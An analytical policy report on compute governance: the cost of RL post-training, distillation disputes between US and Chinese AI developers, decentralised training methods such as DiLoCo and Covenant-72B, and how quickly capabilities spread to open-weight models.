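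The RL stage used 480 chips, 352 to generate rollouts and 128 to update the weights. Each step involved 4,096 rollouts and took about 25 minutes, or 200 chip-hours, which cost about $400 at $2 per chip-hour. Scores were still rising when the run ended, so a richer organisation could have continued training.

Cursor used 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 for its own additional training and RL on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If the other 15% is what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, Cursor used between five and six times as much compute as Moonshot. Cursor doesn't publish a total. As an illustration, suppose Moonshot trained the model's 32 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that would take about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, and Cursor's share would be about 1.6×10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold.

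*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on a coding index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Bringing another developer's model close to the frontier, even in one field, was not cheap. Cursor has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute.

### Renting the training instead of the chips

Organisations without a cluster can post-train a model through a hosted service. Thinking Machines launched one called Tinker in October 2025 and opened it to everyone in December. Customers write a simple script as if for a single processor, and the service adapts it to run on many GPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The largest model on offer that month was Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*. Very few customers could train a model of that size on their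 own hardware.

Tinker relies on low-rank adapters, which are small sets of numbers added to a frozen model. Every customer can use the same frozen model, and only the adapters differ. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* reports that adapters let several training jobs share the same hardware, which should reduce costs. Customers pay per million tokens and can download the result, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*.

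A service like this removes most of the hardware and systems work. The customer still has to supply the tasks and a way to score them, and someone has to judge whether the model is learning what it should. Cursor also updated every parameter of a trillion-parameter model, which Tinker doesn't offer.

### How distillation can replace part of the RL

An organisation can also skip some RL through distillation, which trains its own model (the student) on the outputs of a model that has already been through RL (the teacher). If the organisation can see the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, it can train the student to match those probabilities. Otherwise the student learns from the teacher's finished text, which is all that most users of a closed model receive. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters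 and 3% of the training compute.

Distillation saves the most compute over RL on problems the student rarely solves. Suppose a model with 32 billion active parameters solves a problem once in 100 attempts of 8,000 tokens each. RL needs about 100 rollouts to find one success. Generating and training on them takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2×10¹⁷ FLOP in total. Fine-tuning on one correct 8,000-token solution from a teacher takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 1.5×10¹⁵ FLOP, which is less than a hundredth as much. The teacher's solution also gives the student a target at every token, while RL gives it one score for the whole attempt. Unlike RL, distillation can also work on problems the student never solves.

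This comparison leaves out the compute used to generate the teacher model's output. For example, INTELLECT-3's first fine-tuning stage used about 217 billion tokens, and both main sources contained reasoning that others had generated with an updated DeepSeek-R1. Training on those tokens took roughly 1.6×10²² FLOP. Generating that much text with R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, would have taken about as much compute. Prime Intellect got the data free. Thinking Machines likewise used output from Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the last phase of training Inkling.

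Distillation requires a teacher model that someone has already trained and a strong base model for the student. Copying alone is unlikely to take the student far beyond the teacher. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA, the US broadcaster, that measures against distillation would mainly affect post-training for intermediate releases. He expected limits on rented computing to have a major effect on the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

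### The accusations against Chinese developers

US companies say Chinese competitors have distilled their closed models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It argued that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. By the summer, Anthropic had attributed a further 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*.

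The numbers in Anthropic's September report were much larger. It alleged five campaigns to distil Claude and nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them by Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). It attributed another 12 million over 14 days in July to DeepSeek, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Two days before the report, US security agencies had named six Chinese developers in an alert about distillation. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

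A White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Moonshot denies that distillation explains its progress, and told Chinese media that the gains in Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, came from changes to the model's architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Several AI experts also objected that US officials had published no evidence. China's foreign ministry credited the country's AI progress to "self-reliance" (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*).

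Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot trained K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs. Moonshot could still have used them in a late round of fine-tuning, since DeepSeek's final run for R1 took only about 80 hours. The dates also don't show whether Moonshot used outputs from earlier Claude models.

Anthropic's counts of how much the accused companies used Claude also can't show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from it. INTELLECT-3's first fine-tuning stage used about 6 million examples, so 200 million exchanges would be a very large training set if the developers used them all. But Anthropic itself alleges that some of the traffic served other purposes, such as analysing surveillance images. Anthropic also has a stake in the policy debate. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently supported export restrictions.

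How much RL the distillation saved matters for compute governance, but it is uncertain. If the accusations are right, some developers have replaced part of their RL with training on the outputs of a competitor's model, and chip controls don't restrict access to that model. If that access were blocked, developers could still distil from open models, though these are usually weaker than the best closed ones.

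### How many organisations can do what

The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes Jia Zijian, founder of a Chinese education technology company, as saying that very few firms building AI applications choose to train their own models, and that those that do "don't need very high-end computing power". This is one founder's impression, but if he is right, far fewer organisations post-train models today than could if they had a reason to.

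There is no published count of these organisations, so the last column below is a rough judgement based on the costs and the known cases.

| Work | What it takes | Organisations able to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Improve an open model at a narrow task with checkable answers | A programmer, a hosted service and hundreds to thousands of dollars | Thousands or more |
| Post-train a medium-sized open model across several subjects | About twenty skilled people and $1–2 million of computing | Probably hundreds |
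| Bring a large open model close to the frontier in one field | Realistic tasks, a system to run them and possibly more compute than the base model took | Perhaps a few dozen |
| Pre-train a strong base model | A large cluster and a full research staff | Perhaps one or two dozen, fewer of which publish the weights |

The premise that many organisations can post-train a capable model is therefore right for the first two rows and doubtful for the third. How much this matters depends on the capability. A government worried about a narrow skill that an open model already nearly has should assume that thousands of organisations could train for it, provided they can score the answers. Far fewer could train for a skill that requires frontier-level performance on long, realistic tasks, and the cost of chips is only one of the reasons.

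More organisations can post-train models without training happening in more places. Tinker's customers train on Thinking Machines' clusters, and Cursor bought the inference for its rollouts from Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others. Under such arrangements, many developers could do much of their work on a few suppliers' hardware.

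## Training spread over many sites

The third premise of the argument against chip-based controls is that RL can run on weaker chips and scattered hardware. If so, a developer could improve a model without gathering enough chips in one place for a government to notice. The premise fits some parts of training much better than others. Scattered hardware suits generating rollouts better than updating the weights. Pre-training over the internet works, but still at a scale far below that of the leading companies.

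### One operator or many contributors

Policy debates often confuse distributed training, which has one operator, with decentralised training, which has many contributors. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of distributed training, though OpenAI hasn't published the distances between the data centres. Their example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect pre-trained in 2024 using GPUs on different continents. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) instead contrasts "organizational" with "community-driven" training, and Epoch AI calls both kinds "decentralized".

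Large companies spread their training runs over several sites mainly because of electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that five gigawatts is hard to get in one place and easier to get from several counties or states. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, but Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. The dozen sites would still average more than 800 megawatts each, so spreading the run would not hide it.

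Decentralised projects come mostly from start-ups that want to build models no single company controls. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best-known start-ups had together raised about $145 million, which is very little compared with the budgets of the leading developers.

### Why pre-training favours one cluster

The usual way to train on many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes its own slice of the data, and calculates how its copy should change. All the groups then average their changes before the next step starts. Without this averaging, the copies would drift apart and the developer would end up with many poorly trained models instead of one good one.

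The averaging involves a number for every parameter at every step. Kryś and colleagues give an example in which a step takes 4 seconds to compute and 1 second to synchronise inside a data centre, so the chips are idle for a fifth of the time. Over the public internet, synchronising might take 60 seconds, and the chips would work for only 4 seconds out of every 64, or about 6% of the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that exchanging these numbers while training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years at 60 megabits per second, a typical household upload speed.

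### Synchronising less often

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication") that lets each site work alone for much longer. Every site starts a round with the same weights and takes H ordinary training steps on its own data, where H can be as high as 500. The sites then compare where they have ended up. With M sites, the average change over the round is

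Δ = (1 ÷ M) × the sum over all sites of (weights at the start − that site's weights after H steps)

Suppose one weight starts at 0.500 and four sites move it to 0.460, 0.470, 0.450 and 0.460. The average change is a fall of 0.040, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.460. DiLoCo feeds the average change into a second optimiser, which also uses the changes from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been falling for several rounds will fall somewhat further than under plain averaging. This gives a much better model. In the example from Kryś and colleagues, synchronising every 500 steps raises the share of time the chips spend working from 6% to over 97%.

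The method becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, training would take about six times as many FLOP as on a single cluster to get the same result. Nobody has tested the method near that scale.

DiLoCo also leaves the peak load on the network unchanged, because each exchange still involves the whole model. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) lowered the peak by dividing the model into fragments and staggering the exchanges. With two fragments and H set at 100, the sites exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. They keep training while the data travels, and they send each number in 4 bits instead of the usual 32. In a simulation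 of a 100-billion-parameter model, the chips were busy 95% of the time on links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while ordinary data parallelism needed 300 gigabits per second to reach that level. Larger models are in one respect easier to spread across sites, because the computing per step grows faster than the data exchanged. However, the real training runs in the study were small, with at most 4 billion parameters and two copies of the model.

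*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce only one part of the method, the overlap between training and communication, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The overlap alone barely improved chip utilization at low bandwidth, and training broke down within about 900 steps. The method's stability seems to depend on the staggered schedule.

All of these versions still make fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, removes this wait. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace and sends fragments of its weights to a central program, the syncer. The syncer combines whatever has arrived, favoring learners that have processed more data, and sends back the result. A learner that breaks down misses some rounds and catches up later.

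The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so a chip failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional set-up that can drop failed chips and continue. Scores on standard tests were about the same.

The team also mixed two generations of Google's AI chips, one up to 18% slower than the other. When the syncer waited for every learner, the chips were productive 84% of the time. When it never waited, they were always productive, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short grace period for late learners brought the score back to 37.0 with no loss of working time. Older chips can therefore contribute to a run, provided they aren't much slower than the rest.

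*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. Google ran every site itself, with its own chips and engineers. In the team's largest published comparison with conventional training, the model had 5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3×10²² FLOP. A 10²⁶ FLOP run would be over 3,000 times as large.

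### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Machines that generate rollouts don't need to exchange anything with one another, so the main traffic is weights going out and text and scores coming back. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier worked example come to 64 gigabytes, which takes about nine minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second. The text coming back is much smaller. At roughly 4 bytes per token, an 8,000-token rollout is about 32 kilobytes, and all 8,192 rollouts in a step total about 260 megabytes, which one machine could upload in two seconds on the same link.

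In asynchronous RL, machines keep generating with the old weights during the nine-minute download, and Epoch AI notes that they are often two to five steps behind. Larger models take longer to download, however. At 1 gigabit per second, INTELLECT-3, with 106 billion parameters, would take 28 minutes, slightly longer than one of its RL steps lasted. Kimi K2.5, with 1.04 trillion, would take about 4.6 hours. A large model therefore needs much faster links or a way to send only what has changed.

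Generating also demands less of the hardware than training does. Full training of this model takes about 500 gigabytes of memory, but generating needs only the 64 gigabytes of weights plus some working space. One gaming card can't hold that much, but a few can share it. Kryś and colleagues point out that a single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The model fits only if its weights are compressed to about 6 bits per parameter or less. Compressed weights give slightly different probabilities from the originals, and Prime Intellect had to correct for this kind of mismatch in INTELLECT-3.

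Weak chips also take a long time to finish each rollout. Adding machines produces more rollouts at once but doesn't speed up any single one, because the model writes one token after another. At 20 tokens per second, a machine takes just under seven minutes to write a mathematics solution of 8,000 tokens. A long programming task of 100,000 tokens takes nearly an hour and a half, by which time the model may have been updated several times. Scattered consumer hardware therefore suits short problems better than the long, realistic tasks on which companies such as Cursor now train.

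Once generation is spread over many sites, the weight update remains. Kryś and colleagues say that RL can involve 1,000 forward passes (runs of the model that produce output) for every backward pass that changes the weights. That ratio overstates how much of the work can be spread out, because generation takes a separate forward pass for every token, while the update processes a whole rollout at once. In the earlier estimate, generation made up only a quarter of the total FLOP, though it took more than half of the chip time. A developer can run the update on one modest cluster or divide it among sites with a method such as DiLoCo.

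### What the public runs have achieved

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the largest decentralised RL run that Epoch AI knew of at the end of 2025. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, and had more than 800 nodes generate rollouts while a separate group of machines updated the weights. The system discarded every group of rollouts that carried no learning signal and had to generate more for each update, so the scattered nodes used about four times as much compute as the training machines. The report lists 18 compute contributors, most under pseudonyms.

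The INTELLECT-2 run showed that RL can be spread over many sites, but it did little to improve the model. Kryś and colleagues cite independent tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. They add that the fault may lie with RL methods in general rather than the scattered hardware. QwQ-32B was also already a reasoning model, which left less to gain. Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, presumably because one site was faster or simpler.

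Decentralised pre-training has gone further than its technical difficulty would suggest. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join without permission. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 4.8×10²³ FLOP. Each participant had to provide at least eight Nvidia B200s, data-centre chips a generation newer than the H100. On average, about 17 participants took part in each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

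In each round, participants trained locally for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates. Each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, at 2 bits each, and kept the rest to add to later rounds. This made the exchange 146 times smaller. A program called Gauntlet then tested whether a sample of the submissions reduced the model's prediction error. It also checked whether a participant's update helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, which exposes people who copy someone else's work. About 24 participants submitted updates in a typical round, and the run discarded roughly three submissions in ten.

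The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were working 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues report link speeds of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds, downloading 17 updates of about 2 gigabytes each would take nine minutes. The 70-second average would fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, but the connections would then be eight times as fast, well above what most homes have.

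The finished model performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Llama 2. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text.

A later run used weaker hardware. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, spent 40 days pre-training Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens. The system splits the model itself among the participants, so a machine with little memory can join and nobody holds a complete copy.

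| Pre-training run | Parameters | Hardware | Training compute | Share of 10²⁵ FLOP | Share of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | 6×10²² FLOP | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | At least 135 B200s on average | 4.8×10²³ FLOP | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs | 2.6×10²² FLOP | 0.3% | 0.03% |

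0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes Covenant's claim to the record. It says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over ordinary 1-gigabit connections. The parameter count alone doesn't show which run used more compute, because compute also depends on the amount of training text. The model would have needed about 740 billion tokens to match Covenant-72B's training compute.

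The Covenant run lasted about 80 days, judging by its batch sizes. At the same pace, the network would need more than four years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than forty to reach 10²⁶. But a network of this size could manage a small RL run, even if it were much less efficient at RL, because training Covenant-72B took 28 times as many FLOP as the RL run in the earlier worked example.

### How far decentralised runs could grow

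Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

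Epoch AI doubts that they will hold, more because of the supply of chips than because of the technology. It looks at two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, peaked at 2.4×10¹⁸ operations per second, fast enough for a training run of about 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips would buy roughly a gigawatt site, enough for 3×10²⁷ FLOP. From these precedents, Epoch AI thinks that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but concludes that they won't reach the frontier this decade.

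The Bitcoin comparison is generous, because miners receive a currency they can sell at once, and it isn't clear who would pay contributors to an AI model on that scale. Epoch AI's starting point may also be too high. It puts the network behind Covenant-72B at 9×10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 1/300 of a frontier data centre, but the batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure.

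Decentralised runs could pass legal thresholds without catching up with the frontier, though, because the thresholds stay fixed while runs grow. If they grew twenty-fold a year from Covenant-72B, they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the spring of 2027 and 10²⁶ around the start of 2028, years before matching the leading companies. The public runs of 2026 have not yet grown that fast. Covenant-72B falls within the range that Epoch AI gave for 2025, and Pluralis-8B is smaller. But even matching the Folding@home precedent would be enough to pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

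### What changes for governments

Kryś and colleagues name four effects of distributed training on governance: training becomes harder to detect, it becomes harder to shut down, capabilities spread further, and developers can split their compute to avoid detection.

How easily a distributed run can be detected depends on the size of its sites. A company that spreads a frontier run over a dozen sites still needs each of them to be enormous. A network of a few hundred small contributors has no such sites to detect, though the organisers of these runs have so far been eager to publicise them. Ansari warns that if distributed training continues to scale, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically within a decade. He also cites a more radical sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control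 of the infrastructure. The public runs support a narrower worry, that for now a model well below the frontier could be trained unnoticed.

A true peer-to-peer network would have no operator whom a government could order to stop a training run. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, and the later runs haven't been either. The Covenant team changed the learning rate partway through its run, relied on Gauntlet to choose the contributions, and stored the updates with one commercial provider, Cloudflare. Pluralis-8B had its own operator nodes. A government with jurisdiction over the right people could have halted either run, but this would no longer be possible if the start-ups achieved their stated aim.

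Decentralised training matters most to the spread of capabilities if companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba stop publishing their weights. Others could then pool their hardware to train their own base model, but on present evidence it would be years behind. Epoch AI expects decentralised networks to produce larger open models that trail the frontier. The design behind Pluralis-8B could instead limit that spread, because nobody can download and retrain a model that nobody holds in full.

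Both arrangements share the risk that developers will split their compute. A developer could divide a run among several cloud providers so that no single provider sees enough of it to file a report. Kryś and colleagues think that low-communication methods make this much more feasible, but they are unsure whether anyone will try it. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats distributed training as one of the main ways a catastrophically dangerous model could be produced on small, unmonitored clusters. Modelling by Rahman (2026) suggests that sites below the proposed reporting sizes could together exceed legal thresholds, at extra cost. Governments could respond by lowering the reporting sizes or limiting memory, but this would make monitoring more intrusive.

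Spreading training over many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips that a run needs. DiLoCo raises it slightly, since more sites mean less progress per FLOP. This is why Kryś and colleagues still expect export controls to matter, and they add that the largest companies can quickly adopt any method that works for a volunteer network. Their argument is stronger for the frontier than for a fixed level of capability, which a country might reach by pooling older chips that would not be combined in any single cluster.

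The shift may also change which chip features are worth controlling. Ansari quotes researchers who find restrictions on networking "increasingly questionable", because large runs can now manage with a hundredth of the bandwidth between machines. Kryś and colleagues suggest focusing instead on the links inside a server and the speed of a chip's memory. Low-communication methods still need both. Every Covenant participant, for example, had to supply at least eight advanced chips to hold and train a copy of the model. Slower memory would also slow RL directly, because rollouts would take longer to generate.

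## How long a capability stays with the best-resourced developers

Cheap RL, hosted training services and low-communication methods let more organisations train capable models. Whether that defeats compute governance depends on the government's aim. It may want to oversee or slow the frontier, or to stop one particular ability, such as helping a novice break into a power grid, from spreading. Toner calls these aims "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Fixed-capability targets get harder to meet every year, because the cost of matching any given model keeps falling, which leaves governments with more developers to watch.

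Toner asks readers to imagine that advances in bomb design kept reducing the amount of uranium a weapon needs. Inspectors would start with large enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology hasn't developed that way, but according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, controlling it still took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The essay argues that enforcement was possible only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for frontier training, but a much weaker one for a capability that needs fewer of them each year.

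### One efficiency gain, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what happens to leaders and followers as training becomes more efficient. A developer spends an amount i on training. The price of hardware determines how many operations that buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model performs after that many operations:

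performance = f_algorithms(f_hardware(i))

Both functions improve over time. The cost of training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Each improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the access effect) and raises the level that a given budget can reach (the performance effect).

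Suppose a rich developer can afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and a small one 10²⁴, and that some capability takes 10²⁵ with current methods. Only the rich developer can reach it. A new method then makes training ten times as efficient. The capability now takes 10²⁴ FLOP, so the small developer can reach it too. The rich developer's run now does what would previously have taken 10²⁷ FLOP. Its budget is still 100 times as large, so it still has the better model. A government that wanted its own companies to stay ahead has still achieved that, but one that wanted to keep the capability from spreading has failed.

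With fixed budgets, the same reasoning shows how long a lead lasts:

lag = number of tenfold steps between the budgets × time per tenfold gain in efficiency

If efficiency rose tenfold every two years, the small developer would need four years to match the best model the rich one can train today.

Leaders can extend their lead by increasing their budgets. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues add that efficiency gains don't reach everyone at once. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Methods that leaders keep secret spread through leaks, staff who change employers, and independent discovery.

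Recent leads have nevertheless been much shorter than the formula suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5 and, more speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6×10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 11 times as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, compared with 150 for GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error. Unless the estimate for GPT-5 is far too high, Moonshot probably didn't catch up through better hardware and algorithms alone.

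### When a new method helps followers more

The tenfold gain in the example helps both developers in proportion. RL helps followers more when its returns level off. On Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curve, a follower that has made 90% of the possible gain can be at most ten percentage points behind until the leader moves to a larger base model or harder problems. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Their example is handwritten digit recognition, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. Once a model does a particular job reliably, a better model adds little for someone who only wants that job done, even if the job is harmful.

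Followers also gain when leaders publish their methods. DeepSeek's account of R1 gave every other developer a working RL method for free. A leader that keeps its method secret keeps the performance effect to itself until others work out the method. Realistic practice environments, such as the one Cursor built around its product, are harder to copy than an algorithm.

Distillation only narrows the gap, because it requires a better model to copy from. It may also work better in some subjects than in others. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks in a joint British and American government test. It suggests distillation as a possible reason, which would make sense, since a closed model whose safeguards block such requests provides few examples to learn from. Leading developers can also make distillation harder. Tom's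 Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and that hiding a model's reasoning from users adds another obstacle.

Leaders keep a large advantage in running the model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers a model that needs 100 times the usual inference to perform at its best, so the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. A leader with enough chips for a million ordinary copies could run 10,000, and a follower with enough for 5,000 could run 50. The follower would match the leader on a test but could apply the model to very little work. Ord concludes that heavy inference makes open or stolen weights somewhat less valuable, because whoever has them must still pay to run them.

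He makes an exception for misuse that needs only a few answers. Someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons doesn't need 50 copies and can use all their compute on one question. Since extra inference can make up for weaker training, more models are good enough for this. A few answers also needn't cost much. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack costs about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small group can therefore use a model a few times even in a country with too few chips to use it throughout the economy.

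### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the results are also a rough guide to China's lag.

Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates. A stricter version requires the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

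AISI measured skill at cyberattacks with 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, and a smaller set of simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. Attacking one of these networks involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used this index to place GLM-5.3, its best open-weight model in October 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

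| Measurement | What it compares | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months (6 on the stricter version) |
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Cyber skills | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
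| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Frontier scores | 93 days |

The measurements don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in cyber capabilities had narrowed since 2025, while Epoch AI found that the gap in general capabilities had grown slightly. Tom's Hardware expects the Chinese lag to reach as much as nine months because of tighter limits on rented chips and on distillation, but it doesn't explain how it got that figure.

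Epoch AI gives two reasons why its own figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because developers of open models tune them harder to the public tests. Developers of closed models also sometimes hold back their best models. AISI may have slightly overstated the cyber lag, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

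A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Tom's Hardware reports that the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on a general index compiled by Artificial Analysis, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind. Both reports could be right if the leaders improved sharply in the autumn, though the two comparisons may also rest on different tests.

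These lags measure how long ago the leaders passed the level that followers have now reached. Followers may need longer than that to reach the leaders' current level. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether future open models will match that jump.

After an open release, a capability usually takes longer to reach people with ordinary hardware, because the largest open models need data-centre chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer GPU match frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, a new capability is available within months to people who can rent a few servers, and within about a year to people with a good gaming computer.

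### Preparing before a capability spreads

Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She proposes using it to prepare. To prepare for cyberattacks, a government could help critical infrastructure operators improve their security, encourage companies to build the newest models into defensive software, and plan for recovery after a major attack. For biological attacks, it could require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and fund vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these as a sketch and says she isn't an expert in either field.

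The buffer is longer if defenders learn of a capability earlier or if it spreads later. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments require leading developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. A developer can also give defenders access to a model before releasing it. The measured lags leave out this extra time because AISI's comparisons run from one release to another. To delay the spread, Toner supports limited waits before developers release the weights of models with new capabilities. She opposes trying to prevent the spread permanently, which is how she reads a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track chips, secure model weights and build in safeguards against misuse.

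Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) take a similar position in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. They present it as a complement to limits on development and spread, which become less practical as the number of developers grows and also block beneficial uses.

### Cyberattacks

A few months' lead can be valuable in cyber defence, because attackers can't use a flaw once its owner has repaired it. Some defenders already seem to be using this time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos appeared, and described it as a sign that AI was finding them at scale.

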